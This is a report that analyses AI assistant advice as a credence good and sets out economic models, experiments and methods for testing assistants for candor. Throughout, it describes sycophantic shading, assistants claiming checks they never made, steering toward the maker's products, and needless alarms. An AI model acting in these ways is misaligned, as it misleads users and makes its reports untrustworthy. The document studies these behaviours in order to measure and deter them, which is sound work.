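# Candor as a Credence Good in Markets for AI Advice

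## What a credence good is and why honest advice can be one

A credence good is a product or service whose quality or suitability the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the textbook cases. After a repair, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Economists have studied markets for credence goods since the early 1970s, largely to work out when sellers cheat and which rules stop them.

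Advice from an AI assistant is often a credence good too. Someone who asks an assistant whether a business plan is sound, and is told that it is, may never find out that the plan had a flaw, and won't easily find out that the assistant approves of most plans.

Candor means telling the user what the assistant takes to be true and relevant, including what is unwelcome and what it does not know. Shading means departing from candor, either to please the user or to serve the maker, the company that supplies the assistant. Sycophancy is shading toward what the user already believes or wants to hear. This report distinguishes the maker from the assistant because the maker has revenue to protect and the assistant only produces the answers.

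### Search, experience and credence

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson classified product qualities by when buyers learn them. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before paying. They learn experience qualities, such as the taste of a wine, only through use. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use.

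The class of a good determines what penalty a bad seller faces. A vintner who sells bad wine loses the next sale, but a mechanic who does an unnecessary brake job may lose nothing. As Emons (1997) observed in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, new brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones were faulty. Emons also described the opposite case, in which a wisdom tooth starts to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so a toothache doesn't prove that the dentist was at fault.

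*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses in which economists use the word "credence". In the sense the paper adopts, buyers do not know what they need but can observe the result, such as whether the car runs. Other economists apply the word to products whose buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, such as organic vegetables, tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods and electricity from a low-emission plant.

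Advice can be a credence good in two senses at once. A user who asks for a verdict on her plan doesn't know whether it needs correcting, just as a car owner may not know whether her car needs a repair. She also can't tell whether the answer is candid, because candor depends on how the answer was produced and the text looks the same either way. A shopper similarly can't tell from a can of tuna how the fish was caught. A remedy for one of these problems may not solve the other. A maker that compensates users for bad outcomes doesn't show that its advice was candid, and an inspector who vouches for the process doesn't show that the advice suited a particular user's case.

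Much of what assistants produce is not a credence good, because users can check it. They can run code to see whether it works, or go to a restaurant to see whether it is open.

### Candor and accuracy

Buyers can easily confuse candor with accuracy, and those who do will test for the wrong thing. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) offers a way to distinguish them. It models the true state of the customer's problem, the expert's diagnosis, and the expert's recommendation. A diagnostic error is a gap between the true state and the diagnosis, while a lie is a gap between the diagnosis and the recommendation.

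Suppose, using their figures, that one problem in three is serious, and that the expert always recognises a serious problem but mistakes a mild one for serious one time in five. When he diagnoses a serious problem, the chance that he is right is 0.71. So even if he reports every diagnosis honestly, nearly three in ten of the problems he calls serious are mild.

Dishonest advice can also turn out to be correct. An assistant might expect a plan to fail but praise it because its training rewarded praise. If the plan then succeeds, a record of outcomes would count the episode in the assistant's favour. An auditor who scores an assistant only against the right answers therefore measures a mixture of skill and candor.

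People readily distort their advice when others can't see that it differs from their diagnosis. Vranceanu and colleagues tested their model in a laboratory experiment, where about 60% of participants playing the expert exaggerated the problem when they saw a mild case. About 5.45% never lied, even when honesty cost them money.

### The standard model in numbers

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) introduced what is now the standard model of a credence-goods market. Erlei's *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) works through the model for four sellers competing for four buyers, using the figures from an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The study then has language models play the sellers.

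Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and does not know which. Solving it is worth 10 to him either way. The costly service solves both kinds of problem and costs the seller 6, while the cheap service solves only the small kind and costs 2. Sellers post a whole-number price for each service. Buyers see the prices, then either choose a seller or stay out and get 1.6. A seller whom nobody visits earns nothing. Diagnosis is free and always correct, and a buyer who visits a seller must accept whatever the seller decides.

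A seller can defraud a buyer through undertreatment (giving the cheap service for a big problem), overtreatment (giving the costly service for a small problem), or overcharging (giving the cheap service but billing for the costly one). Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that the buyer is satisfied in three of the four combinations of need and service. The exception is undertreatment, which leaves the problem unsolved, as when a car still won't start after a repair.

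In a market with no rules, a seller who wants only money gives every buyer the cheap service and charges the higher of her two prices. Buyers foresee this. Half of them will get a solution worth 10 and half will get nothing, so a visit is worth 5 on average, less the price. Staying out pays 1.6, so they will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. Competition also pushes sellers to 3, the lowest whole price above the cost of 2. A buyer ends up with 2 on average and a seller with 1.

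With verifiability added, the buyer can see which service he got, but not whether it was the one he needed. The seller must bill for what she delivered, so she can't overcharge, and her profit margins on the two services now determine which one she recommends. If she posts prices of 3 and 8, she makes 1 on the cheap service and 2 on the costly one, so she will sell everyone the costly one. If she posts 3 and 6, she makes 1 and 0, so she will sell everyone the cheap one. The margins must be equal for her to have no reason to misreport the diagnosis, and the model assumes that she is then honest. The costs differ by 4, so the prices must too, and competition drives them down to 3 and 7. The buyer pays 5 on average for a guaranteed solution and keeps 5. A rival who always sold the costly service at 7 would leave him 3, and one who always sold the cheap service at 3 would leave him 2, so neither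 attracts any buyers.

Under liability, the seller must deliver a service sufficient for the buyer's need, which rules out undertreatment, but nobody can check the bill. She will therefore charge the higher price every time, and buyers, knowing this, look only at that price. Her average cost is 4 (half the time 6, half the time 2), so the lowest whole price that leaves a profit is 5. The buyer keeps 5 again. He is overcharged whenever his problem was small, but this does him no harm because he faces a single price for everything. The seller also has no reason to overtreat. In an example from *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a mechanic who replaces the whole cooler when a gasket would do only adds to his own costs.

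| Rule | Prices (cheap, costly) | What sellers do | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any, 3 | Cheap service for all, billed as costly | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3, 7 | The service needed, billed correctly | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | any, 5 | The service needed, always billed as costly | 5 | 1 | 24 |

The total doubles from 12 to 24 because sellers solve big problems under either rule. On average, two of every four buyers have a big problem. With no rules, a seller spends 2 on each of them and solves nothing, a loss of 2. Under either rule, she spends 6 and produces 10 in value, a gain of 4. This adds 6 for each of the two buyers, or 12 altogether. The two buyers with small problems yield 8 each in every case. Prices only move money between buyers and sellers, so the total is 24 under both rules even though their price lists are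 quite different.

### An assistant in the seller's place

Suppose the founder of a small firm asks an assistant to look over a cash-flow forecast before she takes it to a bank. The forecast may have a small problem and need only tidying, or it may have a big one, such as counting the same revenue twice, and she doesn't know which.

The cheap service is an agreeable answer, such as telling the customer that her forecast looks solid and suggesting changes to its layout. The costly service is an unwelcome correction, which costs the maker more because it takes more checking and can annoy a customer who hoped to be finished. Undertreatment is reassuring her when she needed correction, which is what sycophancy amounts to in this case. Overtreatment is needless alarm, such as attaching a list of grave-sounding risks to a forecast that was fine. Overcharging is claiming checks that the assistant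 never made, such as stating that it traced every formula when it traced none.

These categories assume that one service is clearly larger than the other. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer reserve "mistreatment" for markets where services differ but can't be ranked, and the buyer gets one that doesn't fit. They include financial advice, since an adviser on commission may recommend the wrong fund rather than too much or too little of anything. An assistant does the same when it steers users toward a product that its maker profits from. There is ample precedent for the other frauds among human experts too. Covert shoppers have caught dentists recommending treatment that a healthy patient did not need and taxi drivers taking detours.

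The two rules also have counterparts in the founder's case. Verifiability would mean that she can see what the assistant did, through a dependable log of the cells it read and the sums it ran, though she still couldn't tell whether those were the checks her forecast required. Liability would mean that the maker bears the loss if the reassurance proves unfounded. Both are hard to arrange. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that a mechanic who hands over the replaced parts may have taken them from another car, and a log that the assistant writes about itself could be false too. On liability, they note that a repaired car can break down weeks later for unrelated reasons. The founder's bank can likewise turn her down for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

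### Where the analogy fails

Assistants commonly come on a flat subscription, which in the model means the same price for both services, so the maker cannot equalise its margins by pricing them separately. If the fee works out at 5 a question, the maker earns 3 on an agreeable answer and loses 1 on a thorough correction. The uniform price of 5 worked well under liability because the seller had to give the service needed. Without liability, the maker always earns more by undertreating, even if the user can see which service she got. Billing by the amount of text would encourage overtreatment if long answers carry the better margin. Under a subscription, the maker still has an incentive to claim checks that were never made, though the gain is a renewal rather than a larger bill.

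A difference that probably matters more is that the car owner wants the repair he needs, while users of advice often dislike the correction they need. In the model, a solved problem is worth 10 whether it was big or small, and no buyer would choose to leave his engine broken. The founder feels the sting of correction at once, but the benefit (a loan she can repay) arrives later or never becomes visible. If she rates answers or renews her subscription based on how the exchange felt, she rewards the seller who undertreats. The market then fails even though she could, in principle, have judged the advice.

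Finally, makers don't know the truth themselves. In the standard model, the seller diagnoses every buyer perfectly and decides case by case whether to cheat. A maker sets an assistant's training and instructions but does not look at each answer, so shading the truth is more like a policy than a series of lies, and the maker may not have noticed that it has such a policy. This changes the effect liability would have. Dulleck and colleagues remark that a medical expert whose diagnosis may be mistaken, and whom patients can sue for doing too little, has a reason to do too much. Similarly, an assistant whose maker is liable for every missed flaw might well hedge everything and raise needless alarms, which isn't candid either.

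### The market in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model on 936 undergraduates in groups of four buyers and four sellers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. They used the values given above, except that a seller who did not trade also received 1.6. They turned liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on or off in every combination, which produced 16 versions of the market. Liability and verifiability worked as described. With reputation on, buyers could recognise a seller and recall how she had treated them, but not how she had treated others. With competition on, buyers could compare the prices of all four sellers instead of being randomly assigned to one.

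The table shows how often buyers traded in each version, along with efficiency, which is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants realised.

| Trade / efficiency | Neither | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 45% / 18% | 63% / 27% | 73% / 13% | 85% / 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% / 16% | 60% / 30% | 88% / 34% | 93% / 46% |
| Liability | 82% / 84% | 76% / 72% | 99% / 92% | 98% / 96% |
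| Liability and verifiability | 82% / 81% | 76% / 71% | 98% / 88% | 99% / 93% |

Liability accounted for nearly all the improvement. Without it, when buyers and sellers were matched at random, sellers undertreated more than half of the buyers who had big problems (53% with no rules, 60% with verifiability). Buyers in those markets earned about 1.0 a round, when they could have earned 1.6 by not entering the market. Liability raised their earnings above 2, although they also paid more, an average of 7.77 compared with 7.08 with no rules.

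Verifiability should have worked just as well, but on its own it made almost no difference. It depends on sellers posting equal margins for both services, which they did in only about 4% of cases. The most common price pair was 6 and 8, which would split the gains evenly if sellers were honest. But at those prices the seller makes 4 on the cheap service and 2 on the costly one, so she earns more by undertreating. Even when sellers did post equal margins, 40% of the buyers who needed the cheap service got the costly one. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to envy. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller makes 2 on either service, while the buyer gains 6 from the cheap one and 2 from the costly one, and some sellers preferred the even split. This result is a reason to doubt that publishing an assistant's working will be enough to ensure honest advice.

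Reputation drew more buyers in when no rules applied, and it cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. It did not reduce undertreatment (56%, against 53% without it), so it mainly benefited sellers. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may make buyers too credulous. Reputation had large effects in experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, and Dulleck and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that cheating there always came to light. In the credence market, when a seller gave everybody the cheap service, only buyers with big problems found out, about half of all buyers. The chance of discovery is surely lower than half for an assistant that reassures people about forecasts, symptoms and family quarrels.

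Competition cut prices by about two units and led to much more trade. With no rules in force, it left efficiency at 13%, and sellers undertreated 73% of the buyers with big problems. When sellers were liable, competition gave buyers almost all the gains, raising their earnings from 2.12 to 4.56, while sellers earned less than they would have by not trading. Competition raised efficiency by a statistically significant amount only when buyers could verify the service and sellers were not liable.

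Two features of the laboratory made the results better than we should expect from companies selling advice. First, liability was perfect and came at no cost, because the software removed the option of undertreating. No warranty or court will match that, so the 84% efficiency is better read as an upper limit. Second, the sellers were people with consciences. In the market with no rules and no reputation, 27% of them gave every buyer the right service in all 16 rounds, against their own interest. Some companies may do the same, but a buyer can't identify them from their prices.

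### The candor premium

The candor premium is what a maker gains in price, retention or market share because buyers believe its advice is candid. A maker that shades its advice but has a good reputation therefore collects the premium too, while a candid maker that nobody believes collects nothing. Stating that an assistant is honest doesn't help buyers tell the two apart, because the statement is cheap talk, meaning a maker can say it just as easily when it is false as when it is true.

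Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how the premium can vanish altogether. In his used-car example, owners know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so all cars have the same price. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times as much. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so buyers value them at 0.75 on average and won't pay 1. The same shortfall appears at any other price, so no car sells. Akerlof counted this loss of honest trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to the money sellers cheat buyers out of.

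In the standard model, a maker can lose money by becoming candid if buyers can't see the change. Suppose ten makers of equal size all give only agreeable answers, at an average cost of 2 and an average value to the buyer of 5. If one becomes candid, its average cost rises to 4 and the average value of its advice to 10. Buyers who could see the change would pay that maker up to 5 more. Buyers who know only the market average, which has risen by 0.5, will pay 0.5 more to any of the ten. The candid maker therefore gains 0.5 for an added cost of 2, while its rivals each gain 0.5 at no added cost. On these figures, candor covers its cost only in a market of one or two makers. Akerlof made the general point that when buyers judge quality by a market statistic, the return on good quality goes mainly to the whole group behind the statistic, and little of it reaches the seller who supplied the quality.

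Buyers in his story know the average quality of what is on sale and stay away when it falls, but buyers of a credence good such as advice may misjudge that average for years. In the experiment with no rules, buyers kept trading in 45% of cases, even though they would have done better by staying out. A market for AI advice could therefore grow quickly while its candor premium was zero, and rising sales would not be evidence that users were getting candid answers.

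Akerlof also observed that someone able to identify good cars and guarantee them can earn up to the difference between what buyers would pay and what owners would accept. For advice, on the standard figures, candor is worth 5 more to the average buyer and costs 2 more to supply. That leaves 3 per buyer, before subtracting the cost of convincing buyers that they are getting candor.

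## Sorting AI advice by what the user can check afterwards

The cost of convincing buyers that advice is candid depends on how much of it they can check for themselves. Anyone who sells candor or judges claims of candor should therefore start by sorting the advice into four classes: what users can check at once, what they can check later, what they can check only by paying an expert, and what they can never check. The first two classes are experience goods, and the last two are credence goods.

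### The four classes

Code and formulas are the usual examples of advice that users can check at once. Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that adds up last month's sales. She can compare the result with the total on her till and find out within a minute if the formula is wrong, so the assistant's maker has little to gain from a false assurance that it works. But a script that takes card payments may work in every trial and still leak the card numbers, and it would take a security specialist to notice.

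Forecasts and tax filings are among the kinds of AI advice that users can check later. Suppose an assistant tells a business owner that a big customer has an 80% chance of renewing its contract, when the candid figure would have been 60%. She can learn little from one outcome, since a refusal is only twice as likely at 60% as at 80%. After 25 such forecasts, about 20 should have come true if the figures were candid and about 15 if they were inflated like this one, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. Even then, the forecasts might have been too rosy because of poor skill rather than shading.

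Contract reviews and medical diagnoses usually need an expert to check them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on 1,042 questions reviewed by legal experts. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions that required written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct. Answers that scored well for relevance tended to score worse for correctness, so a layperson can't judge whether an answer is right by how well it addresses her question.

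She could pay a lawyer to check the contract, but the assistant's answer affects whether she does. Suppose the lawyer charges 300 and a mistake in the contract would cost her 5,000. If she puts the risk of a mistake at 10%, the check is worth up to 500 and she pays for it. If a confident answer from the assistant has lowered her estimate to 4%, the check is worth at most 200 and she skips it. Shading can thus lower the chance that someone discovers it.

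Some advice can't be checked by anyone, even afterwards. A woman who leaves her partner on an assistant's advice will know a year later whether she is happy, but not how she would have felt had she stayed. A therapist can offer an opinion but can't settle the question. An assistant's praise for a novel can't be checked either, because there is no agreed answer to whether a novel is good, and poor sales don't prove the praise was false.

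Researchers can still measure the average effect of such advice across many people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to repair a personal conflict. No participant could know what she would have done after a candid conversation. A maker, auditor or regulator with access to many users can therefore learn about the effects of such advice in ways that individual users cannot.

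### One answer, several classes

The same advice can fall into different classes for different people. A lawyer, for example, can check a contract review by reading it. A single answer also often contains several kinds of claim. Suppose a founder asks whether to rent a second shop, and the assistant recommends it for four reasons.

| Claim in the answer | Class | How she could check it |
|---|---|---|
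| The rent is 18% of projected sales | At once | Divide one figure by the other |
| Sales will reach 20,000 a month by June | Later | Wait until June |
| The building meets the fire rules | By paying an expert | Hire a surveyor |
| Opening now is better than waiting a year | Never | She can't do both |

The recommendation is only as checkable as its least checkable part. The founder may well do the division, find it correct, and trust the other three claims more. But users will mostly complain about errors they can see, so a maker that responds to complaints will fix those first. Accurate arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of candor about the timing.

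Suppose users catch 90% of shading in claims they can check at once, 40% in claims they can check later, 5% in claims that need an expert, and none in claims they cannot check at all. A maker that shades all four classes equally gets caught in about 34% of instances. A maker that shades only the last two, also equally, gets caught in 2.5%. An auditor who reports one detection rate for the whole product will miss this difference.

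### Do users notice shading?

Some users check AI assistants for sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Users described looking out for stock praise, proposing business ideas they knew were bad, putting the same question to another assistant, and rewording a question to see whether the answer flipped. The study drew on people who had noticed the problem and cared enough to write about it, so we can't use it to estimate how many users never notice.

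Experiments suggest that most people are poor judges of candor. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A user who judges assistants by how biased they seem may therefore distrust the wrong one.

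Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared users' ratings of a model with its behavior. They tested the default GPT-5.4-mini and three versions instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. On a benchmark where a simulated user keeps pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But the 200 people who discussed policy questions with these versions trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5), and their trust in the default and the strongly sycophantic version did not differ significantly. The policy questions were matters of opinion, so participants never saw the failures that the benchmark measured, and the versions also differed in tone. The result still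 shows that trust ratings are a poor way to find shading.

Stock praise is also a poor guide to how sycophantic a model is. The mildly and strongly sycophantic versions each validated users in 94% of responses, so they would have seemed equally flattering. But the strong version accepted the user's framing of a situation in 72% of responses, against 59% for the mild one. It also told both parties to the same quarrel that they were not at fault in 63% of cases, against 41%. A user who knows only one side of the quarrel can't detect this inconsistency.

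Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how shading can mislead even a user who reasons well and doesn't want flattery. Their user has a hunch about how something works and asks an assistant for more evidence. The assistant picks examples that fit the hunch, but she assumes they are a fair sample of the world. Suppose she is guessing a rule for sets of three numbers, and thinks "even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two" are equally likely. If the set 8-10-12 is five times as likely under the narrower rule, seeing it raises her confidence in that rule from 50% to 83%. A second such set raises it to 96%. A fair sample of even numbers would soon have included something like 2-8-14, which rules out the narrower rule.

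Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if each user draws her hypothesis from her current beliefs and the assistant then draws an example from that hypothesis, the probability of choosing any given hypothesis is, on average, the same after the exchange as before it. The examples reflect only what users already believed, yet each user grows surer of her own guess as she sees more of them. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model, in which a perfectly rational user proposes ever bolder versions of an idea because the assistant validates each one.

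Batista and Griffiths then tried the number task on 557 people, with GPT-5.1 supplying the examples. Everyone started with 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Among people using the default chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When the assistant drew on a random list of even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Most people in the random group also failed, but they had become much less sure of themselves. The task was abstract and took about five minutes, and more people in the random group left without giving a final rating, so the gap may be smaller in real decisions. The cause of the gap matters more than its size, because the default chatbot's examples all fitted the true rule and a user who checked each one would have found no error.

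Warning users about sycophancy doesn't seem to help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, analyzed data from 2,610 people who each discussed a real personal dispute with an assistant over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the assistant, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner throughout the chat. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also said that such behavior harms relationships and well-being.

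The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit labels lowered moral trust in the assistant by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. Participants' belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 to 0.09 and their intention to repair the relationship barely moved, but neither change was statistically significant.

The safer conclusion from the study by Ibrahim and colleagues is that the labels had little effect of any kind, even when they stayed on screen for the whole conversation. The researchers conclude that labels change how people see the assistant but not how it influences them, yet the two effects were similar in size. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, and participants' belief that they were right fell by 0.09. The confidence interval for the second drop extends to 0.20, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as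 the smallest effect of interest, so a small effect on influence is still possible. The labels also left the advice in the same class, since a general warning gives the user nothing to check.

### Moving advice into an easier class

Splitting an answer into separate claims lets the user check some of it. If an assistant reviewing a contract names each law it relies on, the user can look up whether the law exists and what it says, though she may still need a lawyer to say whether it applies. When errors are common, a few spot checks will probably find one. If half the citations are wrong, as in the Colombian test, checking three at random will find at least one error about 88% of the time. If one in ten is wrong, the same three checks will find an error only about 27% of the time.

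Someone still has to check the advice, however. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 Americans in which adding reference links to AI search answers increased trust, and did so just as much when the links were broken or invented. An AI's maker can therefore gain trust by making its advice look checkable, even when it isn't.

Splitting also can't catch omissions. Rathje and colleagues found that a one-sided presentation of facts was what made participants' attitudes more extreme and certain, and the facts in such a presentation can all be true. It is worth asking the assistant for the best evidence against its answer and checking that evidence too.

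Some verdicts can be turned into dated forecasts. The founder can check "a 70% chance that sales pass 20,000 a month by June" against the sales figures in June, whereas nobody can refute "the second shop is a good idea". The founder should also ask how likely that outcome would be if the shop were a bad idea, because an assistant could otherwise look right by forecasting something that was nearly certain anyway. This works only for the parts of a verdict that have observable consequences. The woman who left her partner can check a forecast that she would find a flat within three months, but not whether she was right to leave.

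Forecasts are of little use to a user who forgets them, so she needs a log of each question as she worded it, the answer, the date, what she did and what happened. She should keep it herself rather than leave it to the assistant. No single customer will ever rent enough shops to judge the assistant's advice on renting them, since a founder might rent only three in her life. But a bank that offers the same assistant to 10,000 business customers could collect thousands of forecasts in a year, enough to check that advice later.

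### Second opinions

People have long protected themselves against doctors and mechanics by getting a second opinion, but in theory this protection can fail. *Search in Credence Goods Markets* (Liu and Moriya, 2025) starts from a result that Asher Wolinsky published in 1993. If all experts are equally good and honest, and consulting another one costs even a little, customers gain nothing from a second opinion and don't seek one. Any expert can then cheat without being caught, so experts stop being honest.

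Liu and Moriya show that experts can stay honest if they differ in ways that customers care about, such as manner or availability. Customers then shop around for an expert who suits them and discover cheating by accident. Experts stay honest as long as shopping around is easy and the gain from cheating isn't too large.

The prices from the previous section illustrate what "too large" means. At 3 for the cheap service and 7 for the costly one, a mechanic earns 1 on a small problem if he is honest and 5 if he bills it as a big one. If every customer who compares goes elsewhere, cheating is more profitable unless more than four in five customers compare. At 6 and 8, he earns 4 or 6, and honesty is more profitable if just over a third of customers compare.

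Better matching can weaken experts' incentive to be candid. When a platform screens out the experts who would suit a customer least, she is more likely to be happy with the first one she meets and stop looking, so a dishonest expert is less likely to be caught. An assistant that remembers its user's history and adapts to her style may have the same effect.

Consulting a second assistant takes a minute and is often free, and people already switch between assistants for reasons unrelated to honesty. In Liu and Moriya's model, these conditions favor candor. But the model assumes that customers prefer the cheap recommendation, which is also the one that exposes a cheat. With AI advice, the unwelcome recommendation is the one that exposes a sycophantic assistant, and a user who gets two conflicting answers may keep the one she likes. Unless she asked the assistant to be harsh, she would usually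 do better to give the unwelcome answer more weight, because the assistant's maker had less to gain from it.

Liu and Moriya also assume, as the standard model does, that experts always diagnose correctly. AI assistants make mistakes, and different assistants often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models agreed substantially even on questions both got wrong.

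Choosing assistants from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In the same study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection. The study also found that more accurate models have more closely correlated errors. As assistants improve, they will probably make fewer mistakes, and a second opinion will probably catch a smaller share of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, though this was based on only 46 questions.

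Users also cannot find an assistant that makes independent errors by looking for one whose answers seem different. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured shared errors among 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models whose answers to open questions were closest in meaning scored 0.141, and pairs whose answers were furthest apart scored 0.139. A better predictor was how much one model's text helps a program compress the other's, after adjusting for which characters each uses. By this measure, shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Few users could run this test, but an auditor or a large buyer could.

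These studies count wrong answers to exam questions, which are mostly honest mistakes. It may be a bigger problem if different models slant their advice in the same way, because all their makers have an incentive to please users. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

Suppose 30% of business plans have a serious flaw, and an assistant misses 20% of these flaws but never faults a sound plan. Its approval lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 7.9%. If a second assistant with independent errors also approves, the chance falls to 1.7%. But if the second assistant misses 60% of the flaws that the first one missed, the chance falls only to 4.9%. The second opinion is still worth having, but it removes less than half of the remaining risk instead of nearly four-fifths.

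Rewording the question may help a user more than switching assistants. Naveed and Fain compared feedback on the same piece of work with and without a comment from the user. In untied comparisons, the default assistant was more positive with the comment 94.7% of the time when the user said she really liked the work, and 79.5% of the time when she said she had written it. A user who wants a second opinion should therefore present the plan without saying whose it is, what she hopes to hear, or what the first assistant concluded.

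When only an expert can check the advice, many people will now consult an assistant before they pay the expert. Schneider, Meub and Bizer (2016), in *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services*, studied a similar situation in the laboratory. Buyers received an imperfect hint about how serious their problem was before they met a seller, who could cheat only by overtreating them. The hints led to more trade and more solved problems overall, but sellers cheated buyers with bad hints more often and those with good hints less often.

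If one problem in three is serious and hints are right 80% of the time, a hint that a problem is serious raises the chance that it is to two in three, and a reassuring hint lowers it to one in nine. Buyers who have been warned of a serious problem therefore find an expensive recommendation easy to believe. A sycophantic assistant creates the opposite risk by reassuring people who have serious problems. Buyers in the experiment were less willing to accept expensive treatment after a reassuring hint, so a founder whose assistant has reassured her about a contract may well reject a lawyer's correct advice to renegotiate it.

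## Testing an assistant for candor

A specialist can learn things about an assistant that its users can't, because she can ask it questions whose answers she already knows and repeat them hundreds of times with one detail changed. The right method depends on the kind of advice. Some methods require knowing the right answer in advance, while others require only an outcome that can be observed later. When advice can never be shown to be right or wrong, she can only compare opinions.

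### Covert shoppers

Economists measure fraud in credence-goods markets by sending out covert shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers but already know what they need. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review several such studies. In one, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 (27.8%) recommended treatment anyway. Dentists did this significantly more often when the patient appeared to have low socio-economic status. In another study, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged. Insurance agents in India recommended a suitable product to covert shoppers as little as 5% of the time.

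These studies are slow, and they usually measure a profession rather than a seller. The patient could not realistically visit the same dentist 180 times, so the study shows how common needless treatment is among Swiss dentists but not which dentists to avoid. An assistant starts each new conversation afresh if the tester turns off any memory feature, so a script can put 180 cases to it in a few minutes and produce a failure rate for that assistant alone. At ten cents a conversation, the study would cost 18 dollars.

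Preparing the cases accounts for most of the expense. To test reviews of cash-flow forecasts, an accountant might write 200 realistic forecasts and count the same revenue twice in 100 of them. The share of flawed forecasts that the assistant approves is its undertreatment rate, and the share of sound ones that it calls flawed is its overtreatment rate. She needs both rates, because an assistant that called every forecast flawed would have an undertreatment rate of zero. If she can also see which files the assistant opened, she can measure overcharging by counting the checks it claimed but never made.

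Some makers already run similar tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an automated audit in which a program turns handwritten outlines into detailed scenarios that pressure the model. Grok 4.20 validated users' delusions in 2% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1 and 4% for Grok 4.

Covert shopping works only where the tester knows the right answer. She can plant a flaw in a forecast or a contract, but she can't test relationship advice this way. The failure rate also mixes skill with candor, as any score against right answers does, because an assistant that fails may have missed the flaw or may have found it and not reported it.

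### Paired prompts

To separate skill from candor, the tester can give the assistant the same case twice, changing only something that shouldn't affect the answer. Suppose the assistant reviews 100 forecasts, each with a planted flaw. It misses the flaw in 45 when the user is the forecast's proud author, but in 20 when she is a lender reviewing a stranger's application. Lack of skill can account for about 20 of the 45 misses, while the other 25 depended on who was asking.

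Naveed and Fain used several standard kinds of pair, in which the user states an opinion, suggests a wrong answer, asks "are you sure?", or says that she wrote the work she wants reviewed. On one set of questions about controversies in language-processing research, the default GPT-5.4-mini matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. The accuracy-first version did so 54.8% of the time and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%, although only their hidden instructions differed. Both model makers and the companies that build products on their models write such instructions. A score for the bare model may therefore not apply to the finished product, so the tester has to test the product itself.

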